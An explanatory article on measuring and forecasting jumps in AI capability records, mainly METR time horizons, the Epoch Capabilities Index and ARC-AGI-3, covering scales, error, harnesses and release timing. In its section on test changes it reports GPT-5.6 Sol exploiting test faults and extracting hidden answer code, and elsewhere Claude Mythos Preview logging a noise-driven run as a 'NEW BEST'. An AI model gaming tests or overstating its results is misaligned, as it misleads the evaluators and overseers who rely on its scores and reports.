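# Interpreting and Forecasting Sudden Jumps in AI Capability Measured at Irregular Intervals

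## Capability records and why they move in steps

Organisations that test AI score each new model on some measure of what it can do and track the record, which is the best score so far. The record stays flat for weeks or months, then jumps when a developer releases a better model. The jumps vary in size and spacing, so it is hard to say how fast AI is improving.

On 24 February 2025, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Seven weeks later, OpenAI released o3, which doubled Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on a widely watched measure of how long a task a model can handle. Sixteen weeks after that, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 77% higher than o3. Someone who correctly calculates the score's doubling time will get 50 days from o3's gain alone and 137 days from GPT-5's.

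### Terms

The examples in this table all come from the jump that o3 made, from 60 minutes to 121.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Record | The best score any model has reached on a measure up to a given date | On 1 May 2025 the record was 121 minutes |
| Jump | The rise from one record to the next, with the date of the new record | From 60 to 121 minutes, on 16 April 2025 |
| Interval | The time between two successive records | 24 February to 16 April: 51 days |
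| Multiplier | The new record divided by the old one | 121 / 60 = 2.02 |
| Log size | The logarithm of the multiplier; in base 2 it counts doublings | log₂ 2.02 = 1.01 doublings |
| Growth rate | Log size divided by elapsed time | 1.01 / 51 = 0.0198 doublings a day, or about 0.6 a month |
| Doubling time | The time in which the measure doubles at a given growth rate | 51 / 1.01 = 50 days |

Logarithms are useful here because the total size of successive jumps can be found by adding their logarithms instead of multiplying their multipliers. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to GPT-5, the record rose by a factor of 2.02 × 1.77, or 3.57. In doublings, that is 1.01 + 0.82 = 1.83. A 77% rise is a multiplier of 1.77, or about four fifths of a doubling.

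### How to read the two main measures

The minutes in the table are time horizons, a measure from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, proposed it: the 50% time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled human takes, that a model completes with 50% success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the organisation posts its results, sets out the procedure. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks it takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. (For the rest it relies on estimates.) It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the results:

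chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the length of the task, β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer, and h is the horizon. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is one half.

So o3's 121 minutes describe the difficulty of a task, not how long o3 works on it. METR notes that models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A model with a two-hour horizon can also have much better or worse than even odds on a particular two-hour task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks are also tidier than most paid work because they are self-contained and a program can check the answer.

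The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, addresses a different difficulty. A benchmark, meaning a standard set of test questions or tasks, separates models only while some of them fail it, and most benchmarks wear out within a few years or even months. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, worked out how to stitch many of them together, using models that have sat several of the same tests as the thread. Epoch AI now combines 41 benchmarks in this way. The formula is a close relative of METR's:

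expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability (its ECI score), D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, or how sharply it separates models near that difficulty. The fit estimates all three together from benchmark results, without using release dates or computing power. In an example from Epoch AI, WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model that rises from 140 to 150 on the index should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. Because the same gain in capability can produce such different score increases, a jump on any single benchmark is not reliable evidence of a jump in capability.

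ECI points have no natural zero. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Choosing 30 and 50 instead would have kept every difference the same but raised the ratio of the two scores from 1.15 to 1.67. Ratios of ECI scores therefore have no meaning, and a jump has to be stated in points. Epoch AI reports that five points corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon when the index was launched. This correspondence is less surprising given that the logarithm of the horizon has the same place in METR's formula as C has in Epoch's. Ho and colleagues found that their capability estimates tracked log horizons closely, with an R² of 0.85 (1 would be a perfect fit).

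Because Epoch fits all the models jointly, new results can shift an old model's score on the index even if nobody has retested that model. The index also gives each model a single number, which hides specialisation. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their capability score predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images.

### The example series

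Four models are enough to show most of the arithmetic. Their time horizons come from the table METR (2026) published in January with Time Horizon 1.1, its enlarged suite of 228 tasks.

| Model | Release | Horizon (minutes) | Interval (days) | Multiplier | Log size (doublings) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 60 | – | – | – |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 121 | 51 | 2.02 | 1.01 |
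| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 214 | 113 | 1.77 | 0.82 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 320 | 109 | 1.50 | 0.58 |

These values are for teaching. They have wide margins of error (170 to 729 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5) and predate a correction METR made in March 2026.

The series is also deliberately simpler than the real succession of records. No other model with a value in the January table set a record between those in the series. Claude Opus 4 came out after o3 but reached only 101 minutes. But METR had re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured on its older suite, and the record rose in more steps on that suite. xAI's Grok 4 reached 109 minutes there and Claude Opus 4.1 reached 114, both above o3's 94 and below GPT-5's 138. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI released five days before Claude Opus 4.5, reached 173. The order could differ on the new suite, where o3's estimate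 rose by 29% and GPT-5's by 55%. METR added GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and Google's Gemini 3 Pro to the new suite in February 2026, and either may belong between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

Leaving one model out of a record can change how fast progress appears to be at each step. On the old suite, the record rose from GPT-5's 138 minutes to Claude Opus 4.5's 289, a multiplier of 2.09 over 109 days. Including GPT-5.1-Codex-Max splits that rise into two jumps, one of 1.25 after 104 days and one of 1.67 five days later. Read separately, they give doubling times of 319 days and 7 days. The total growth and total time are the same in both cases, so the more than fortyfold difference in rate probably doesn't reflect a real acceleration in AI progress in the third week of November.

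### Why the record is a staircase

A capability record moves in steps because of how it is defined. On any day t, the record is the highest score among all models released by then, so it can never fall. It can rise only on a day when somebody releases a model, because a published model's ability stays roughly the same. Most releases do not raise it. Claude Opus 4 did not, though it was much better than Anthropic's previous model. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) applies the same rule under the name "SOTA on release" (SOTA stands for state of the art), adding a model to the series only if it beats every earlier release.

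Testing also makes the intervals between results more irregular. An evaluation takes METR at least one to two weeks, and the result often appears later than that. In METR's log, results appear on the day of release for o3, after 25 days for Claude Opus 4.5 and after 39 days for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Measured by posting dates, o3 doubled the record in 12 days rather than the 51 between release dates. The example series therefore uses release dates.

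The lag also affects what people believe the record to be. When Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, made her forecasts for 2026 on 14 January, the longest measured horizon was Claude Opus 4.5's, as she recalls in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). OpenAI had released GPT-5.2 in December, but METR did not add it until 4 February. Some models never get a value. METR warns readers not to treat its results as a complete record of the most capable models, and lists Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 among the recent ones without a horizon. If one of those would have set a record, the jump recorded for the next measured model includes both gains.

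### Published steps and underlying ability

Research can continue while the record is flat. The public record stayed at 121 minutes from 16 April to 7 August 2025, but OpenAI was probably making progress throughout those 113 days. Developers train and test models for some time before releasing them, so each step in the record shows when a gain in ability became public.

Irregular release dates alone can't explain the unevenness of the example series. Suppose the horizon of the best model in existence, public or not, doubled smoothly every 113 days, the average pace of the series, and developers released the best model on each date in the table. The record would still move in steps, with multipliers of 1.37, 2.00 and 1.95, because a longer wait leaves more growth to appear at once. The actual multipliers were 2.02, 1.77 and 1.50, and the largest came after the shortest wait.

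Measurement error could easily account for the rest. METR (2026) reports that the choice of tasks often creates uncertainty of a factor of 2 in both directions, which is as large as any jump in the series. Companies may also hold models back for different lengths of time before release. Ability itself may also have improved unevenly, which does seem to happen. Epoch AI found that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, brought a one-off jump in performance as well as a faster trend. Three jumps are too few to tell these explanations apart.

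There is now some direct evidence of the gap between public records and private ability. METR spent 11 weeks in 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that speeds up its own development) reports that the data included test scores for three internal models better than any the public has seen. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, allows that the public models alone could support a case for a single step at Anthropic's Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress, but he thinks this case fails once the internal models are included. The data come from one company, and Anthropic redacted parts of METR's report. They still show that a record of public models can support different conclusions about the same months than a record of the best existing models.

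### Where the frontier stands

The example series ends in November 2025, and the frontier has moved a long way since. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, reached about 12 hours. That was twice the figure for GPT-5.2, though METR's confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, from a starting point of about five hours. One model covered more than half of that distance, measured in doublings, within weeks.

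In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its time horizon plot and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Its update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covers public models. The new plot includes tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. The article also reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but that models remain weaker at work that calls for judgment. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra led the ECI when *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested them on tasks from Epoch's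 own office, but neither met Epoch's standard for an employee.

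## What a multiplier measures and how uncertain it is

The multiplier for o3's jump is 2.02 whether the two horizons are in minutes, hours or working weeks, because a change of unit multiplies both records by the same number, which cancels in the ratio. The scale also has a true zero, since a horizon of zero minutes would mean no task at all. Statisticians call this a ratio scale, and one record can be "twice" another only on such a scale.

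ECI points form an interval scale with no natural zero, so only differences between scores are meaningful. The ratio of two differences is still meaningful because it stays the same when the scale is shifted or stretched. On the original scale that Ho and colleagues used, GPT-4 scored 1.60, o1-mini 2.16 and GPT-5 2.65, so o1-mini was about halfway from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

To turn a difference in capability into a multiplier of the time horizon, Ho and colleagues fitted this relation:

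horizon = e^(3.69 C − 4.58)

The predicted multiplier between two models, which is the ratio of their horizons, is e^(3.69 × the difference in C). GPT-5 and o3 differed by 0.14 in C, so the predicted multiplier is 1.68. METR measured 1.47 on its older suite and 1.77 on the enlarged one.

### Percentages and odds

Percentage scores have a zero too, but their ratios are misleading. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of small puzzle games that come without instructions. When the foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50%. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7% for the new model. The best score therefore rose by a factor of 125, while the share of points missed fell from 99.5% to 37.3%, a factor of only 2.7. There is no obvious reason to prefer points gained to points missed, so the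 first ratio does not show that GPT-6 Astra is 125 times more capable.

The ratio also depends on how many easy games the designers included. If a tenth of the games had been so easy that both models got full marks on them, the scores would have been 10.5% and 66.4%, a factor of 6 apart.

Odds deal with part of this. The odds for a score are the score divided by what is missing from 100%, so 0.50% becomes 0.005 and 62.7% becomes 1.68, a multiplier of about 335. Odds give the same factor whether one counts successes or failures. They also fit the ECI formula, which one can rearrange as:

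log(odds) = α(C − D)

If the S-shaped curve is right, the change in log odds on a single benchmark is proportional to the change in capability, but the ratio differs between benchmarks. With the slopes from Epoch AI's example, a ten-point rise on the index multiplies the odds by 2.2 on WeirdML and by 8.2 on ARC-AGI. Without a slope for ARC-AGI-3, we can't convert its multiplier of 335 into index points.

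The odds multiplier is also very sensitive to small score differences near 0% or 100%. A starting score of 0.25% instead of 0.50% would have doubled it. According to MindStudio, a software company, the benchmark scores how efficiently a model acts compared with a human baseline, so the 62.7% is not a success rate and odds of 1.68 are not the odds of solving a game.

### Is any scale the right one?

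Replacing every horizon with its logarithm or square root keeps the models in the same order but changes the relative sizes of the jumps. If test results only establish which model is better, then whether one jump was twice as big as another depends on the choice of scale. The ECI's intervals depend on the assumption that every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve, and a different curve might fit about as well and space the models differently. Benchmark designers also aim new tests at what current models can almost do, so the tests change along with the models.

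Multiplying the time a task takes a person by ten may not always add the same amount of difficulty for an AI, so minutes of human time may also be an uneven scale, although they look more reliable than index points. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) tested this with 228 tasks and 26 models. METR's formula assumes that difficulty for the AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Fithian instead estimated the curve's shape from the data and found it nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are multipliers of 10.

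Treating minutes as amounts of capability also gives odd results. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the horizon from somewhere around 5 hours to about 12. Measured in minutes, that is a bigger advance than everything from the first computer to Claude Opus 4.5, even though it is a little over one doubling.

The objection seems right about capability in general, but it weakens a forecast on a stated scale much less. "The record on this suite will pass eight hours by July" is true or false whether one plots minutes or logarithms, because changing the scale converts the threshold and the record alike. The objection matters more for claims about speed. A horizon that doubles every four months grows steadily on a logarithmic scale and accelerates in minutes, so anyone who says that progress is speeding up has to name the scale. In a January post on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) defended the measure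 on similar grounds, arguing that the important results were the slope of the long-run trend and the date it implied for a one-month horizon, rather than the exact horizon of any model.

Such a forecast doesn't carry over to other kinds of work. The same post reports that horizons are fairly similar in mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer-use tasks. Doubling the horizon also doesn't double the work people can hand over, since the remaining failures tend to be more complex and take more labour to fix. For some work, improvement can't be expressed as a multiplier because models have had no successes to measure it from. In METR's November update, according to Newsroom America, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful.

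### Level, speed and productivity

The multipliers so far compare levels, while a speed multiplier compares two rates of progress. The level can rise even as progress slows. GPT-5 raised the record by a factor of 1.77, but at 0.0073 doublings a day, compared with 0.0198 for o3, which gives a speed multiplier of 0.37. Speed multipliers are valid on the ECI, even though ratios of levels are not, because a rate is a difference divided by time.

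People often confuse both with a productivity multiplier, which is how much more a person gets done in an hour. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview shows how far apart productivity and speed can be. Anthropic asked its technical staff how much more productive the model made them than they would be with no AI at all. The answers varied widely, with a geometric mean of about 4×. Anthropic nevertheless estimated that the effect on its overall rate of progress was below 2×. (The card's slope ratio for Mythos Preview, between 1.86 and 4.3, is a speed multiplier too, but it comes from test scores.)

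Part of the gap arises because faster staff speed up only the work that people do. Suppose half the time on a project goes to waiting for training runs. If staff do the other half four times as fast, the project takes 62.5% as long as before, and progress is 1.6 times as fast. Even if staff worked infinitely fast, progress would only double. Anthropic makes the same point about computing power, which researchers need to test promising ideas at scale. It also expects diminishing returns to research effort, so that doubling everyone's output would make progress much less than twice as fast.

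Economists summarise such effects in an elasticity, the percentage by which progress speeds up when researchers' output rises by 1%. If the elasticity ε is constant, then:

speed multiplier = (productivity multiplier)^ε

Anthropic thought that doubling the speed of progress would take a productivity uplift roughly ten times as large as the 4× its staff reported, so perhaps 40×. If speed scales as productivity raised to a power ε, then 40^ε = 2 gives an ε of about 0.19, and a 4× uplift speeds up progress by 4^0.19, or about 1.3×. This is a rough reconstruction, since Anthropic's published conclusion is only "below 2×", but it shows how a fourfold productivity gain can produce only a modest gain in speed.

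The survey is also weak evidence about productivity itself. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that in informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic's employees put their speed-up as high as 12×. METR considered these polls very weak evidence because staff put little effort into their answers and individual gains differ from company-wide gains. METR itself estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed around 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI.

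An elasticity of 0.19 would turn a 12× uplift into 1.6×, which falls within METR's range. But the baselines differ, because the April survey compared work with AI to work without it, whereas METR compared late 2026 with a period when researchers already had AI assistants.

### How smooth progress produces a sudden jump

A score can jump even when the underlying ability improves only gradually. If a task has 100 steps that must all succeed, and each step succeeds or fails independently, the chance of finishing the task is the success rate per step raised to the power of 100.

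| Success per step | Success on a 100-step task | Longest task with 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% | 14 steps |
| 96% | 1.7% | 17 steps |
| 97% | 4.8% | 23 steps |
| 98% | 13% | 34 steps |
| 99% | 37% | 69 steps |

Success per step, in the first column, rises by one percentage point per row. Someone who tested only the 100-step task would see almost no success in the first three rows and then what looks like a breakthrough. The same improvement from the top row to the bottom can be reported as a 4% rise in success per step, a fivefold fall in errors per step, a fivefold rise in the 50% length, or a 62-fold rise in success on the long task. Real models can correct some of their mistakes, which weakens the effect, but a large multiplier on an all-or-nothing task may still reflect a small change in reliability.

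In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected examples of tasks on which small models did no better than chance and large ones suddenly did well. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that most of these sudden rises appeared under scoring rules that gave no credit for partly correct answers. When they rescored models' arithmetic by how close each answer was to the correct one, performance improved smoothly with model size.

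Given later findings, the scoring rule explains some thresholds but probably not all of them. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) found that performance on some benchmarks stayed at chance until a model's error in predicting text fell below a certain level, even when scoring gave partial credit. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) found that sudden rises faded as models trained on material relevant to the test.

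### The error in a jump

METR's 95% confidence interval for GPT-5's horizon is 117 to 480 minutes, which overlaps most of the 170 to 729 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. If the errors in the two estimates were independent, their variances on a logarithmic scale would add, and the multiplier of 1.50 between the models would have an interval of about 0.54 to 4.1. Because that interval includes values below 1, Claude Opus 4.5 could easily have the shorter horizon.

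The errors are not independent, because both models attempted the same tasks. If METR overestimated how long people need for some of those tasks, both horizons come out too long and the ratio barely moves. With s₁ and s₂ as the standard errors of the two log horizons and ρ as the correlation between the errors:

variance of the log multiplier = s₁² + s₂² − 2ρs₁s₂

Here s₁ and s₂ are about 0.36 and 0.37. A correlation of 0.5 would narrow the interval to between 0.73 and 3.1, and a correlation of 0.8 would narrow it to between 0.95 and 2.4. These correlations are only illustrations. In its post on limitations, METR says only that the error bars for comparisons between models are "a bit smaller".

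METR's published intervals don't measure the uncertainty of a jump between two models, because METR computes them separately for each model. It uses bootstrapping, which means drawing a random set of tasks from the suite, fitting the curve again and repeating this many times. An interval for a jump needs a small change to this procedure, which is to draw the same random set of tasks for both models, fit both curves and record the ratio each time.

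Even then, only the shared part of the error cancels. When METR enlarged its suite, the multiplier from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 2.09 to 1.50, although neither model had changed.

Records also tend to be too high, because a model is more likely to score highest when error has raised its score. Suppose five models have the same horizon and the error on each is as large as GPT-5's. If the errors are independent, the best of the five will typically appear to have a horizon 52% longer than it is. If the models share four fifths of the error variance, the figure is 21%, because an error that moves all five scores together doesn't affect which is highest. The bias grows with the number of models compared. A record inflated by error is also harder to beat, so the interval before the next record tends to be too long. The largest jump in a series is the one most likely to be partly due to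 luck.

Anthropic reports an example from its own testing. A user asked Claude Mythos Preview to make a program run faster. After finishing, the model ran about 160 more experiments, most of them reruns of identical code. It noted a stable median of about 7.58 microseconds, but logged a run of 7.473 microseconds, roughly two standard deviations faster, as "NEW BEST". In 160 draws from a bell curve, three or four should be at least that good by chance. The program had not become any faster, despite the 1.4% improvement in its recorded best time.

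The same kind of selection affects the tasks. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts take within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of 4. The lengths of the tasks that appear longest are therefore probably overestimated, which especially inflates the horizons of the strongest models. METR's rough correction lowers those horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out anything from 0% to 60%. Better human timings would help, since METR has human timings for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

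### Changes in the test

Some jumps come from changes in testing, curve fitting or scoring. In a mild case, METR corrected its fitting procedure in March 2026. The procedure had included a penalty on steep curves, which made every curve slightly too flat and gave strong models horizons that were too long. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier ones less. If the correction had lowered Claude Opus 4.5's horizon by the full 20% and left GPT-5's unchanged, the multiplier between them would have dropped from 1.50 to 1.20.

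Horizon estimates near the upper end of the task suite are more sensitive to small changes in the data. METR counted all of Claude Opus 4.6's attempts at tasks under 15 minutes as successes. This could only raise the model's success rate, but its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The model's failures on a few very easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallow. Without those failures, the curve was steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length. Separately, leaving out the public tasks cut the horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours and 11 minutes.

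How evaluators treat cheating can matter more than any of this. METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol exploited faults in the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated with its standard setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
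| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

The first and last rows differ by a factor of at least 24, or more than four doublings, for one model on one set of tasks. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, so it was not a neutral choice.

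The harness can have a comparable effect. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test and controls, among other things, what the model can remember. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. ARC Prize scored the same model at 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations. The change in harness multiplied the odds by roughly 600, more than the multiplier of 335 between the March record and Astra's score on the Standard harness.

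TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* adds that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points above its result at maximum effort in the Standard harness. The most widely shared comparison was between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW had also published it before noting that Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The like-for-like scores in that harness are 62.7% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol. The harness also affected Sol's results. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the effect of retaining reasoning and compressing conversations in July. On one game where no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with OpenAI's harness.

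Time horizons are less sensitive to the harness, but it still affects them. In January, METR ran five models on its old tasks with both its old and new software. The multiplier from o3 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 1.30 with the old software and 2.10 with the new. Some of that difference is random variation between runs, though o3 scored significantly better with the old software.

### Which jumps to compare

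Two jumps are comparable if all the scores behind them come from the same tasks, harness, scoring rule and fitting method, and if every score lies within the range the test can measure. For Time Horizon 1.1, METR puts the upper limit of that range at 16 hours. The comparison should use multipliers for time horizons, points for the ECI, and log odds for percentages, which should come from a single benchmark and not be close to 0% or 100%. A speed multiplier can be compared only with another that has the same baseline period.

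If the test changes between two records, measuring the jump requires retesting the old record-holder under the new conditions and taking the difference between its new score and the new record-holder's. Each jump also needs its own uncertainty interval, and when the intervals overlap heavily there is no good reason to rank the jumps by size. The three jumps in the example series are comparable because all four horizons come from the January version of one suite, but their multipliers of 2.02, 1.77 and 1.50 are too uncertain to show that the jumps were getting smaller.

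## Which stretch of time a jump belongs to

Dating o3's jump by METR's postings instead of by release makes it look more than four times as fast, although the multiplier doesn't change. The rate depends on which event is used to date each model, and at least six events could be used.

| Event | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| End of training | When did the underlying ability first exist? |
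| First internal use | When could the model start speeding up its developer's own research? |
| Evaluation | When did somebody obtain the score? |
| Announcement | When did the public and competitors learn about the model? |
| General release | When could anyone use it? |
| Entry in a public tracker | When could a forecaster have known the record? |

Capability charts usually use release dates, mostly for convenience, since developers publish those but often keep earlier dates in a model's development private. Dror Poleg's site Old/New, for example, plots the running maximum of METR's time horizons for 26 models by release date.

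Tracker dates are the worst choice for measuring a rate, because they partly reflect the evaluator's workload. Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, but METR added it 77 days later, on 3 February 2026. METR added GPT-5.2 the next day.

### The delay before release

GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*. *OpenAI releases a 'still limited' GPT-4* (Guzman, 2023) reported its release on 14 March 2023, which was 195 to 225 days later, depending on the day in August that training ended.

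OpenAI released ChatGPT, which ran on the weaker GPT-3.5, on 30 November 2022, and GPT-4 followed 104 days later. Lee puts the time horizons of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at about 30 seconds and 4 minutes, which is three doublings. Most of that progress had probably happened before ChatGPT came out, because GPT-4 had finished training about three months earlier. Dating the two models by their releases would instead put all three doublings within the 104 days, or one every 35 days.

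The end of training isn't a precise date either, because OpenAI kept changing the model. Outside experts began probing it in August 2022. The system card distinguishes an early version, which OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions, from the launch version, which the company was still testing on 10 March 2023. A score should carry the date of the version that produced it, because dating the launch version's scores to August would include improvements made later.

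The delay can be much shorter. Anthropic gave its staff access to an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026 and published the system card 42 days later, on 7 April. This count starts at first internal use, so it isn't directly comparable with GPT-4's delay.

The release date can also depend on the user. Anthropic later released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had safeguards that blocked high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 had those safeguards lifted and was available only to a small number of trusted partners. A record in cybersecurity might therefore have a restricted release date but no general release date.

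A delay changes the measured rate only if it differs between models:

interval between releases = interval between ends of training + later model's delay − earlier model's delay

Suppose two models finish training 100 days apart. If both wait 60 days for release, their releases are also 100 days apart. If the second waits only 20 days, the releases are 60 days apart, and progress measured by release date looks 1.67 times as fast as it was. The error matters less over long periods. If delays fell from 200 days to 50 over three years of releases, the growth rate calculated from release dates would be about 14% too high.

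The average delay of released models also underestimates the average for all models, because it leaves out those still waiting. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three unreleased Anthropic models from METR's report of 5 November 2026. Anthropic had finished training them in July, August–September and September–October. By the report's date, the first had waited at least 97 days. METR also identified a model from 2022 that Anthropic never released, so a series based on release dates omits it.

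Including unreleased models can change the estimated pace. Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 reported that the company's progress had sped up by a factor of 1.7. METR's figure was 1.9. According to Infobae, METR said its figure was higher because it included new models Anthropic had not yet released.

### When the change fell between two readings

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research Claude performs. Claude "leads" a piece of work if it can complete most of it from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led under 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August.

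Statisticians call a change like this interval-censored. The two readings show that the share rose by at least 25 points between February and August, but not when in that period it rose. The average rise was about four points a month. This figure is approximate because the readings are dated only by month, so the gap between them could be anywhere from five to seven months, which gives between 3.6 and 5 points a month.

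A straight line between the two readings assumes that the share rose by the same number of points every month. Other paths also fit the readings, such as one with pauses or a sudden rise when staff got a better model. The table uses readings of 1% in mid-February and 26% in mid-August.

| Path | Share in mid-May | Date it would pass 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line in percentage points | 13.5% | February 2027 |
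| Straight line in log odds | 5.6% | October 2026 |
| A single step on an unknown day | 1% or 26% | No prediction |

The jump could plausibly have happened in something close to a single step. Mint reports that in August AI either collaborated with people or led in more than 90% of the work. This implies that AI collaborated on about two thirds of the work, one level below "leads", and a somewhat better model could have moved a lot of that work up at once.

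This uncertainty about the path also makes extrapolations uncertain. Mowshowitz quotes one by Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and research is plausibly close to full automation by the end of that year. The two endpoints alone aren't enough to justify dates that precise.

More readings would help date the jump. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chart goes back to August 2025, and the company plans to publish the index regularly. A May reading of 2% or 25% would show in which half of the period most of the change happened.

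This problem affects the developer's private ability but not a public record dated by release, because the record changes on a known day.

### The interval that has not finished

The time since the latest record is also an interval, though nobody yet knows how long it will be. On 1 February 2026, METR's January table showed three finished intervals, of 51, 113 and 109 days, and Claude Opus 4.5's record had stood for 69 days.

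Leaving out those 69 days gives an average interval of 91 days. Omitting unfinished intervals tends to make records look too frequent, because long intervals are the most likely to be unfinished when somebody looks. Suppose half of all intervals last 50 days and half last 150, and an observer watches for 100 days after each record. The observer will see only the 50-day intervals finish and will conclude that the average is 50 days, when it is 100.

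Treating the 69 days as a finished interval is worse in this case, because it counts a record that hasn't happened and lowers the average to 85.5 days.

Survival analysis, which medical statisticians developed for studies in which some patients are still alive at the end, counts the unfinished interval as "longer than 69 days". Let S(t) be the probability that an interval lasts longer than t days, and f(t) the probability density of its ending at t. Each observation then contributes a different term to the likelihood, which is the probability of the data under a given model:

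- a finished interval of t days contributes f(t)
- an unfinished interval of u days contributes S(u)
- an interval known only to have ended between a and b days contributes S(a) − S(b)

The simplest model has a constant chance λ of a new record each day, so that S(t) = e^(−λt) and f(t) = λe^(−λt). Multiplying the terms for the three finished intervals and the unfinished one gives:

likelihood = λ³ × e^(−λ(51 + 113 + 109 + 69)) = λ³e^(−342λ)

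This is largest when λ = 3/342, or one record every 114 days. The unfinished interval adds 69 days of waiting without adding a record.

The Kaplan–Meier method does not assume a constant chance. In this example, it amounts to filling in the unfinished fourth interval with the average of the finished intervals longer than 69 days. Those were 109 and 113 days, so the fourth interval becomes 111 days and the overall average 96. Under the constant-chance model, the expected further wait is 114 days however long the record has already stood, so the fourth interval becomes 69 + 114 = 183 days.

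| Treatment of the 69 days | Average interval |
|---|---|
| Leave them out | 91 days |
| Count them as a finished interval | 85.5 days |
| Kaplan–Meier | 96 days |
| Constant chance of a record each day | 114 days |

The last two rows differ because the methods make different assumptions about long waits. Kaplan–Meier can't allow for an interval longer than the longest one in the data, which is a serious limitation with so few intervals. But the constant-chance estimate is also very uncertain because it uses only three records, and its approximate 95% confidence interval runs from 40 to 550 days.

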